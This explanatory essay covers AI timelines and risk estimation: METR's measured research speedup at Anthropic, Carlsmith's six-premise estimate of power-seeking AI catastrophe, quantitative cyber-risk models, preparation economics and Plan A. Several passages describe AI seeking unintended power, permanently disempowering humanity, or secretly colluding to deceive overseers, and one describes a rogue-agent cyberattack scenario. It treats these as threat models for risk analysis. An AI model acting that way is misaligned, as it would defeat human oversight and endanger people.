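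The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed of 1.3, and with 80% of the extra speed due to AI, AI's contribution would be only 1.24. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the model gave an 80% chance to a contribution of 1.2, 16% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7, and that METR's findings were four times as likely at 1.4 as at 1.2, and ten times as likely at 1.7. The updated probabilities would be 43%, 35% and 22%. A forecaster who believed either the August model or METR's figure should therefore have doubted the other. Accepting both, as the filter does, gives an earlier date than either position justifies.

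Lifland and colleagues know that the model failed. They looked for the reason in its inputs and structure but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main result. Their final forecast doesn't depend on the filtered model, since most of the simpler methods also point to 2027. But those methods mostly draw on Anthropic's own records of the past year or so, and if Nostalgebraist is right about that year, most of their forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

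At OpenAI and Google, AI appears to be far behind *AI 2027* in the length of tasks it can do. Naam compared the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at each company with the length the scenario implies for the same models. The scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times as long. Even if impossible tasks explain much of that gap, it is odd for AI to be five months ahead of the scenario in speeding up research and so far behind it in doing the work. Anthropic may be well ahead of its rivals, AI may speed up research mainly through short tasks that people check, or one of the measurements may be badly wrong.

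### What full automation would lead to

A SAR in 2027 would not guarantee superintelligence soon afterwards. Tom Davidson's 2023 model was the first to quantify this feedback. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now expects AI research to become fully automated considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power.

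He divides the feedback into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI had brought a large rise in labour. He also thinks the third link is somewhat stronger, because reinforcement learning had made progress easier. The more someone doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration, the more they should revise their view of the third link, because something else must explain the faster progress.

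The second link changed least. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the severe bottlenecks that some economists predict, but a shortage could still begin later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case a company would need bigger training runs to keep discovering better ones. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, which Davidson counts in favour of continued acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's view.

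## From arrival dates to probabilities of harm

Even forecasters who knew exactly when strong AI would arrive would not know how much harm it would do. To estimate a risk, forecasters multiply the probability of arrival by the probability that arrival leads to a stated harm. There is far less evidence for the second probability, which often matters more to the estimate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

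The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The paper estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI will seek power that nobody meant it to have and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans which take account of what power over people would achieve.

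He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
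| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Arrival appears only in the first premise. Raising that premise's probability to 95%, which many forecasters would now find reasonable, brings the overall estimate to 7.5%, and certainty would bring it to only 7.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which he could not have reached by changing only the probability of arrival.

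He asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Assigning low values to all the premises gave about 1%, and assigning high values gave about 40%.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. The table shows some of the answers.

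| | Premise 1 (arrival) | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
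| Superforecasters, 2023 median | 80% | 58% | 5% | 1% |

Thorstad and Levinstein gave the same probability of arrival, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of 600,000. The superforecasters thought arrival was more likely than Carlsmith did, but their probability of catastrophe was a fifth of his.

Much of the disagreement about premises 4 and 5 concerns warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI's abilities jumped suddenly or many systems secretly colluded to deceive people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was far more pessimistic, noting in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that governments had not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19. Carlsmith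 replied that nuclear accidents had changed policy, and that if an AI system killed 50 million people, countries would probably respond with research bans. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough but thought one unlikely, because few systems would be able to do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

### Do long chains of premises push the answer down?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. Six steps then multiply to about 1.6% and three to about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

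Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact answer if each one takes full account of the earlier premises, but people find that hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments and companies are equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has an 80% chance if they handle AI badly and a 20% chance if they handle it well, so its overall chance is 50%. A forecaster who uses 50% for all three, ignoring what each failure implies about the next, gets 12.5%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%. The first failure is evidence that people are handling AI badly, which raises the chance of the second to 68%, and after two failures the chance of the third is 76%.

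The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, lower than their direct estimate of 1%, partly because the median answers to different questions come from different people.

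Carlsmith replied that a short argument can obscure how many things have to be true. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning really is tiny, and a forecaster should break it into parts. If a hidden factor links several premises, the forecaster can correct for it by making that factor a premise, as with good and bad handling in the example above. Carlsmith also offered a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the numbers to match the longer version.

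Soares suggested writing out survival as a chain of conditions too. If survival requires 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without meeting all three conditions.

Soares tested the effect on himself. His answers to the three-premise version multiplied to 77%, and his quick answers to the six-premise version multiplied to 69%. The longer chain lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, which is small compared with the 72-point gap between 77% and 5%. Most of that gap comes from different beliefs about AI.

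### A model in periods

Carlsmith's first premise has one deadline, so arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2068 count the same. A forecaster who thinks the date affects the danger needs a model that splits time into periods.

The first step is to define the harm precisely enough that people can agree later on whether it happened. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a thousand times as much damage. The example here uses a disaster that AI causes or enables, that costs at least $1 trillion, and that happens within five years of the arrival of strong AI. Counting from arrival gives every arrival date the same amount of time for harm to occur. With a fixed deadline of 2036, early arrival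 would look more dangerous because it left more years for something to go wrong.

The forecaster then divides the future into periods and takes the probability of arrival in each from an arrival distribution, such as the ones the AI Futures Model produces. If there is a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2031, the probability for 2029–31 is 25%. For each period, the forecaster also estimates how likely the harm is if strong AI arrives then. The total is

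P(harm) = Σ P(arrival in period *i*) × P(harm | arrival in period *i*)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Probability of harm given arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| 2029–31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 2032–36 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.75 | | 0.1225 |

The risk from strong AI that arrives by 2036 is therefore about 12%. The remaining 0.25 of probability covers strong AI arriving later or never. Those outcomes carry risks too, and a fuller model would add a row for them.

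Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how far the answer moves.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Move 0.20 of probability from 2027–28 to 2032–36 | 10% |
| Move 0.20 of probability from 2027–28 to after 2036 | 8% |
| Halve the probability of harm given arrival in 2027–28 | 9% |
| Halve the probability of harm in every period | 6% |
| Make arrival in 2027–28 certain | 20% |

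Moving probability between periods changes the total risk by the amount moved times the difference in danger between the periods, here 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.02. If strong AI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, moving its arrival within the ten years would not change the total. The 8% in the third row is partly misleading because the calculation excludes the risk that moved past 2036.

The probability of harm also depends on the shape of the arrival distribution. The two forecasters compared in the first section both had a median ten years away, but gave 29% and 8% chances of arrival within five years. If the probability of harm is 0.20 after arrival in the first five years and 0.10 after arrival in the next five, the first forecaster's total probability of harm from arrival within ten years is 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 7.9%. The second's is 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.42 × 0.10 = 5.8%.

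### Why dates and harm go together

In the example, later arrival is safer. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect early arrival to be dangerous if it comes from a rapid rise in AI's abilities: people have less time to see small-scale failures and correct them, society goes through more upheaval at once, and whoever is a few months ahead has a larger advantage. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if strong AI came after 2070.

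The same cause can also affect both when strong AI arrives and how much harm it does. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, strong AI will arrive early and then keep improving quickly. If governments deliberately slow AI down, it will arrive late, and governments willing to do that would probably also be careful about how companies use it. In both cases earlier arrival is associated with more danger, but only partly because of the date itself.

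In the sensitivity table, moving 0.20 of probability to 2032–36 gives a 10% total probability of harm only if the futures that moved become as safe as the others in that period. If a chip shortage caused the delay, researchers would have more years to work on safety, but nobody would have become more cautious. The probability of harm in those futures might then fall from 0.20 to 0.15 instead of 0.10, which would make the total 11%. A delay could even increase the danger if it came from a war that left countries racing to build military AI.

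### Uncertain inputs

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each one at random from a range of plausible values, shows how widely the total could vary.

If the inputs are correlated, the draws have to be correlated in the same way. Suppose the probability of arrival in 2027–28 is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, the probability of harm given arrival in those years is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and everything else is fixed. The averages are still 0.35 and 0.20. If the computer draws the two independently, the total probability of harm is 6%, 8%, 10.5% or 24.5%, each equally often, and the average is 12% as before. If the two high values always occur together, and so do the two low ones, the total is 6% half the time and 24.5% the other half, and the average rises to 15%.

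The average of the product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. A simulation that draws related inputs independently therefore gets both the average and the spread wrong. Carlsmith tried sampling his own premises and noticed that this narrowed the range of 1% to 40% somewhat but failed to capture some correlations.

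### Quantitative risk models in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have used such methods for decades. In 1975 American nuclear regulators published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues explain that this approach works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI.

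*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the nuclear and aerospace methods into a workbook that takes assessors through possible hazards and combines the results into a report card. Its formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that misuse leads to harm. The first factor is an arrival forecast for a single capability. Assessors choose from broad likelihood bands spanning orders of magnitude, so they don't have to decide between 3% and 4%.

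The research organisation SaferAI asks for more exact numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, divide each into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI's ability, such as test scores, ask experts how each factor would change at different scores, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. For cyberattacks, the expected damage in a year is

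number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high, because the factors are multiplied (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with each level defined by the hardest test task that AI could reliably solve. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they answered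 again.

The modellers fitted a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. If these are 10, 60 and 20 respectively, the mean is 25. Each run of the simulation took the values for all factors from one randomly chosen expert, which preserved any tendency for an expert who was pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others.

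Because the human experts took weeks or months to estimate the factors, the modellers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts and estimate them for all nine scenarios. On the scenario that the human experts had also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times Claude's.

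In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these falls partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. If the range in the example above narrows from 10–60 to 15–25, the mean falls from 25 to 20, even though the most likely value is still 20.

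These models estimate the risk at a given level of ability, but not when AI will reach that level. To get the risk for 2028, a forecaster has to weight the risk at each level by the probability that AI will be at that level in 2028, just as the model in periods does with arrival dates.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Much of the case against such estimates appears in the modellers' own reports. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. One of their nine experts apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. The models also leave out some links between factors, such as the possibility that more attackers may try if attacks become more likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and that most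 current models assume, with little justification, that inputs are independent.

The lack of data is a deeper problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert judgement and Monte Carlo simulation where data are scarce, but neither creates new evidence. A simulation can turn nine people's guesses into a smooth curve, which may look like a measurement to anyone who doesn't know where it came from. Experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. Forecasters of an AI takeover also have to reason about an event that has never happened, and they can't learn from repeated trials.

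The usual defence of numerical estimates is that vague words are worse. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the recorded damage doesn't change, the model is probably wrong and its builders can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" doesn't allow the same check. Numbers also show where people disagree, as Carlsmith's reviewers found. Murray and colleagues hope to test their models by publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack.

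That defence works well for cyberattacks, where damage happens every year, and much less well for existential catastrophe. It also justifies using numbers, but not the number of digits reported. The invented model above gives 12.25%, but varying its uncertain inputs gave totals from 6% to 24.5%. A forecaster reporting such a result should give the range and name the input that affects the total most. In this model, that input is the probability of harm if strong AI arrives by the end of 2028. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.35, with the other inputs at their central values, raises the total from 7% to 17.5%, while raising the probability of arrival in that period from 0.15 to 0.55 raises the total only from 8% to 16%.

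## Preparing for scenarios before they arrive

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a harm only needs to know whether its probability is high enough to justify preparing, so even a range as wide as 6% to 24.5% can be enough to decide.

### When preparation pays

A measure is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the loss and *B* is the part of the loss that the measure would avoid. If a measure costs 1 and would remove a fifth of a loss of 100, *B* is 20, and the measure is worth buying when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. Every total in that range is above 5%, so a planner who accepted the model could buy the measure without settling the dispute about its inputs.

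| Measure | Pays if the probability of the loss is above |
|---|---|
| Costs 1, avoids 20 | 5% |
| The same, but has other uses worth 0.5 | 2.5% |
| The same as the first, but does 2 of harm in any case | 15% |
| Costs 1, avoids 2 | 50% |

The last row matters because planners often know little about *B*. If they can't tell whether a measure would remove a fifth of the loss or a fiftieth, the break-even point could be 5% or 50%, and no forecast of arrival will narrow that range.

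The rule uses the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of arrival. If strong AI would have a one in five chance of causing the loss, the first measure is worth buying only if the chance of arrival is above 25%. The two forecasters compared in the first section both give a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, so both would buy a measure that lasts that long. Only the first would buy one that lasts five years, because the first gives a 29% chance of arrival by then and the second gives 8%.

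### Lead time

Preparation also has to finish in time. If a project takes four years and the warning comes one year ahead, waiting for the warning means finishing three years late. The project has to start before there is any warning, even though the case for it looks weakest then.

Suppose the first measure in the table takes four years to prepare. Waiting three years to start would delay completion from year 4 to year 7. The first forecaster gives a 14.2% chance that strong AI arrives between those dates, and the second gives 20.4%. If strong AI causes the loss one time in five, the delay adds an expected loss of 0.142 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.57 on the first forecast and 0.82 on the second. Waiting saves the cost of 1 only if something makes the work pointless in the meantime, such as strong AI arriving early or proving harmless. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of that is above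 57% on the first forecast, or 82% on the second.

Slow projects are harder to justify if strong AI might arrive very early. A four-year project started in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2030, but Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. They advise starting at once and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

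### Scenarios instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, not to settle on a date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible, serious and demanding situations, especially ones nobody is ready for, and work out possible responses. Sarma and colleagues think agencies should prepare for an early arrival of strong AI in the same way. They also think preparing for a hard scenario often produces tools that work in easier ones.

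Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that governments routinely have to make security decisions without knowing where technology is heading. Since they can't remove the uncertainty, they need strategies that hold up when predictions fail. One such strategy is to shorten response times, because a government that can act within a year of a warning has less need to predict events a decade ahead.

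An agency that follows this advice still needs at least rough probabilities, because it can't prepare for every plausible disaster and has to judge which ones are above the break-even point. Sarma and colleagues also ask for conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a policy would change that chance.

They sort policies by what should prompt them:

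- Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. Planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines here.
- Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, because it takes years to pay off and is expensive to stop and restart.
- Help for workers can wait until job losses or falling wages appear in the data. But governments have to build the systems for it beforehand, since expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work.

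The rule for workers assumes that disruption takes years. If AI automated much cognitive work at once, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

Planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI reaches certain milestones, such as completing software projects of several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance, and argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues would rather have officials track several indicators continuously, because annual reviews would be too slow if strong AI arrived in the late 2020s.

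Several organisations already use scenarios to plan for AI. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set of possible futures, updating scenarios first developed in 2023. CFG's *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test a policy against each. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports an exercise in which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and worked back to what would be worth doing in 2026 in either case. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and security experts looked for "no regrets" actions. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and do not depend on a single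 milestone.

### Rehearsing the day after

RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI" to find out what the US government would need in a crisis. Participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours from policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Sessions last two hours, so they averaged about 13 players each.

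*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

Another scenario concerned the development of AGI itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

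The exercises also produced lists of things to build. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, and playbooks for using these in a crisis.

Two hours of role play is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. It is better for finding out what a government would lack in a crisis, and much of that takes a long time to put in place. A government can't build a disease surveillance system during an outbreak, for example. Agreeing beforehand on what it means by AGI would take very little effort, and disagreement over the term affected the advice in the Two Moonshots sessions.

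### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's experience illustrates why Sarma and colleagues distrust automatic triggers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, ties safety measures to thresholds of AI ability, including the ability to speed up AI research. The wording has since changed (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

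Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. The new threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic said it meant the overall pace. Under Cotra's assumptions about labour and computing power, with Epoch AI's growth rates, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about a quarter faster.

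Cotra summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not reached the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Brinsa reports that the private version gave an estimate of just under two, and that METR therefore thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

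In early November Anthropic wrote in a draft share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 6 November Cotra argued that it already had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said on 9 November that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

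The measurements could not settle whether the threshold of 2 had been reached, because the confidence interval of METR's estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. That left the decision to the judgement of a company that was about to sell shares. Measurement is also slow. If the pace of progress has doubled, a company that spends six months confirming it will make a year's progress at the old pace in the meantime. Allowing Anthropic to act on what it *expects* avoids this delay, but makes the trigger depend even more on judgement.

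Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion to Sarma and colleagues. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He wants companies to keep commitments tied to thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find a reason why it doesn't. He would let companies change the rules, but would make this much harder when a model is about to cross a threshold.

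Each side is right about different responses. If crossing a threshold leads only to an outside review and more frequent reporting, the response can be automatic because a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm that halts a company's research would be very expensive, and few companies would honour a commitment to halt because of an estimate between 1.5 and 2.8.

### Plan A

Some preparation aims to change when strong AI arrives. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed recent plan of this kind. AI Futures Project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

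Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate advanced AI together, so that each can take time over safety without worrying that the other is racing ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that only licensed data centres could run large numbers of AI chips, and that each country's auditors would inspect the other's sites. Together, the two countries would account for 98.5% of the chips. Even if one secret project held all the rest, the monitored chips would outnumber its own by 66 to 1.

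*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) sets out a timetable in which AI improves rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on making AI reliably do what people intend. Millions of these AIs are then put to work. The plan assumes it will take about ten years for anyone to assemble a significant amount of untracked computing power. Even on this slower path, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year.

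Much of the work has to be done before a scenario arrives. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that governments would need devices to verify what data centres are doing, a record of where AI chips are, limits on computing budgets, protection for whistleblowers and enough staff who understand AI. The verification technology alone would take one to two years to develop.

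If work on verification started in December 2026, it would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. That would be early enough in a scenario where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. But under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, TED-AI could well arrive before the work is finished unless somebody slows development by other means. In August, members of the Project published tentative proposals for regulating American companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

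Critics mostly doubt that Plan A is politically feasible. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't settle who keeps the lead. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might not accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. One reader of the Project's announcement objected that the plan requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and that it omits the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies.

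Others see chip tracking as the start of a surveillance state. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in the technology industry tend to mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. His reply is reasonable for large data centres, but tracking would have to become more intrusive if small collections of chips became dangerous.

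These objections make a deal less likely, but preparing for one may still be worthwhile. If verification technology cost 1 unit to develop and a successful deal would prevent a loss of 1,000 units, the technology would be worth developing as long as it raised the chance of such a deal by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### What preparation can cost

The break-even rule can easily justify too much, because almost any probability is above the break-even point if the loss is large enough. Sarma and colleagues note that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and when the break-even probability is one in a thousand, nobody can estimate the true probability well enough to say whether it is higher or lower. The rule is most useful for measures that are worth taking at probabilities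 people can reasonably argue about.

People who call for preparation can also lose credibility. If preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss is above 5%, then it is right to prepare for a 10% chance, but nine times out of ten the loss won't occur and the preparation will look like a mistake. People may then ignore the next warning. Forecasters can reduce this risk by giving probabilities instead of a single year, and governments can reduce it by choosing measures that have other uses.

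Forecasts can also affect when strong AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind it. Predictions of early strong AI attract money and talent, which may bring it sooner. If governments believe that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage, they may also take fewer precautions, as some players did in RAND's exercise. But an alarming forecast could lead to regulation that slows AI down, and there is little evidence about which effect is larger.

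Hasty rules can do harm whether or not strong AI arrives. Compliance costs favour large companies over new ones, and limits on open-source models may concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly drafted rules could also prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. In the first table, side effects worth 2 raise the break-even probability from 5% to 15%.

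Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, prefer strengthening society's general resilience to many kinds of shocks over drastic measures against superintelligence. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would make society more fragile. RAND (2026) gives another reason to invest in resilience. It suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent condition, in which case a country's gains from AI will depend on how much is left after the losses from those incidents.

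Resilience does well under the cost rule because it helps in many scenarios. It helps least against a loss that nobody can recover from, such as AI permanently taking power from people. How much to rely on it therefore depends on the probability of such a loss, which Carlsmith's reviewers put anywhere from almost zero to more than 75%.

### Measures for early and late arrival

The table applies both rules to measures discussed above. The estimate of one to two years for verification comes from Plan A, and the other times are rough judgements.

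| Measure | Time to prepare | If strong AI arrives by 2028 | If it arrives after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis playbooks and exercises | Weeks to months | Useful | Useful if kept up to date |
| Outside assessment of AI companies | Months | Useful | Useful |
| Whistleblower protection | Months to a year | Useful | Useful |
| Disease surveillance and cyber defence | Years, with some early gains | Partly ready | Useful, even without strong AI |
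| Verification of computing | 1–2 years | Possibly too late | Useful if governments want a deal |
| Better unemployment insurance and retraining | Years | Mostly too late | Useful |
| Strict limits on today's models | Months | Could prevent great harm | Costly for years, with little benefit |

The first four measures are worth starting under either forecast. Verification and help for workers are also worth starting now, because arrival may not be early and waiting would delay them further. Only the strict limits depend heavily on the arrival date, so a planner who is unsure of the date could draft them now and decide later whether to bring them into force.

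Outside assessment is a good place to begin preparing because it also improves forecasts. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecast substantially, although Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Governments that want to act on such assessments will need a legal right to see the same evidence as the assessors, and passing a law to grant that right takes longer than an assessment like METR's.
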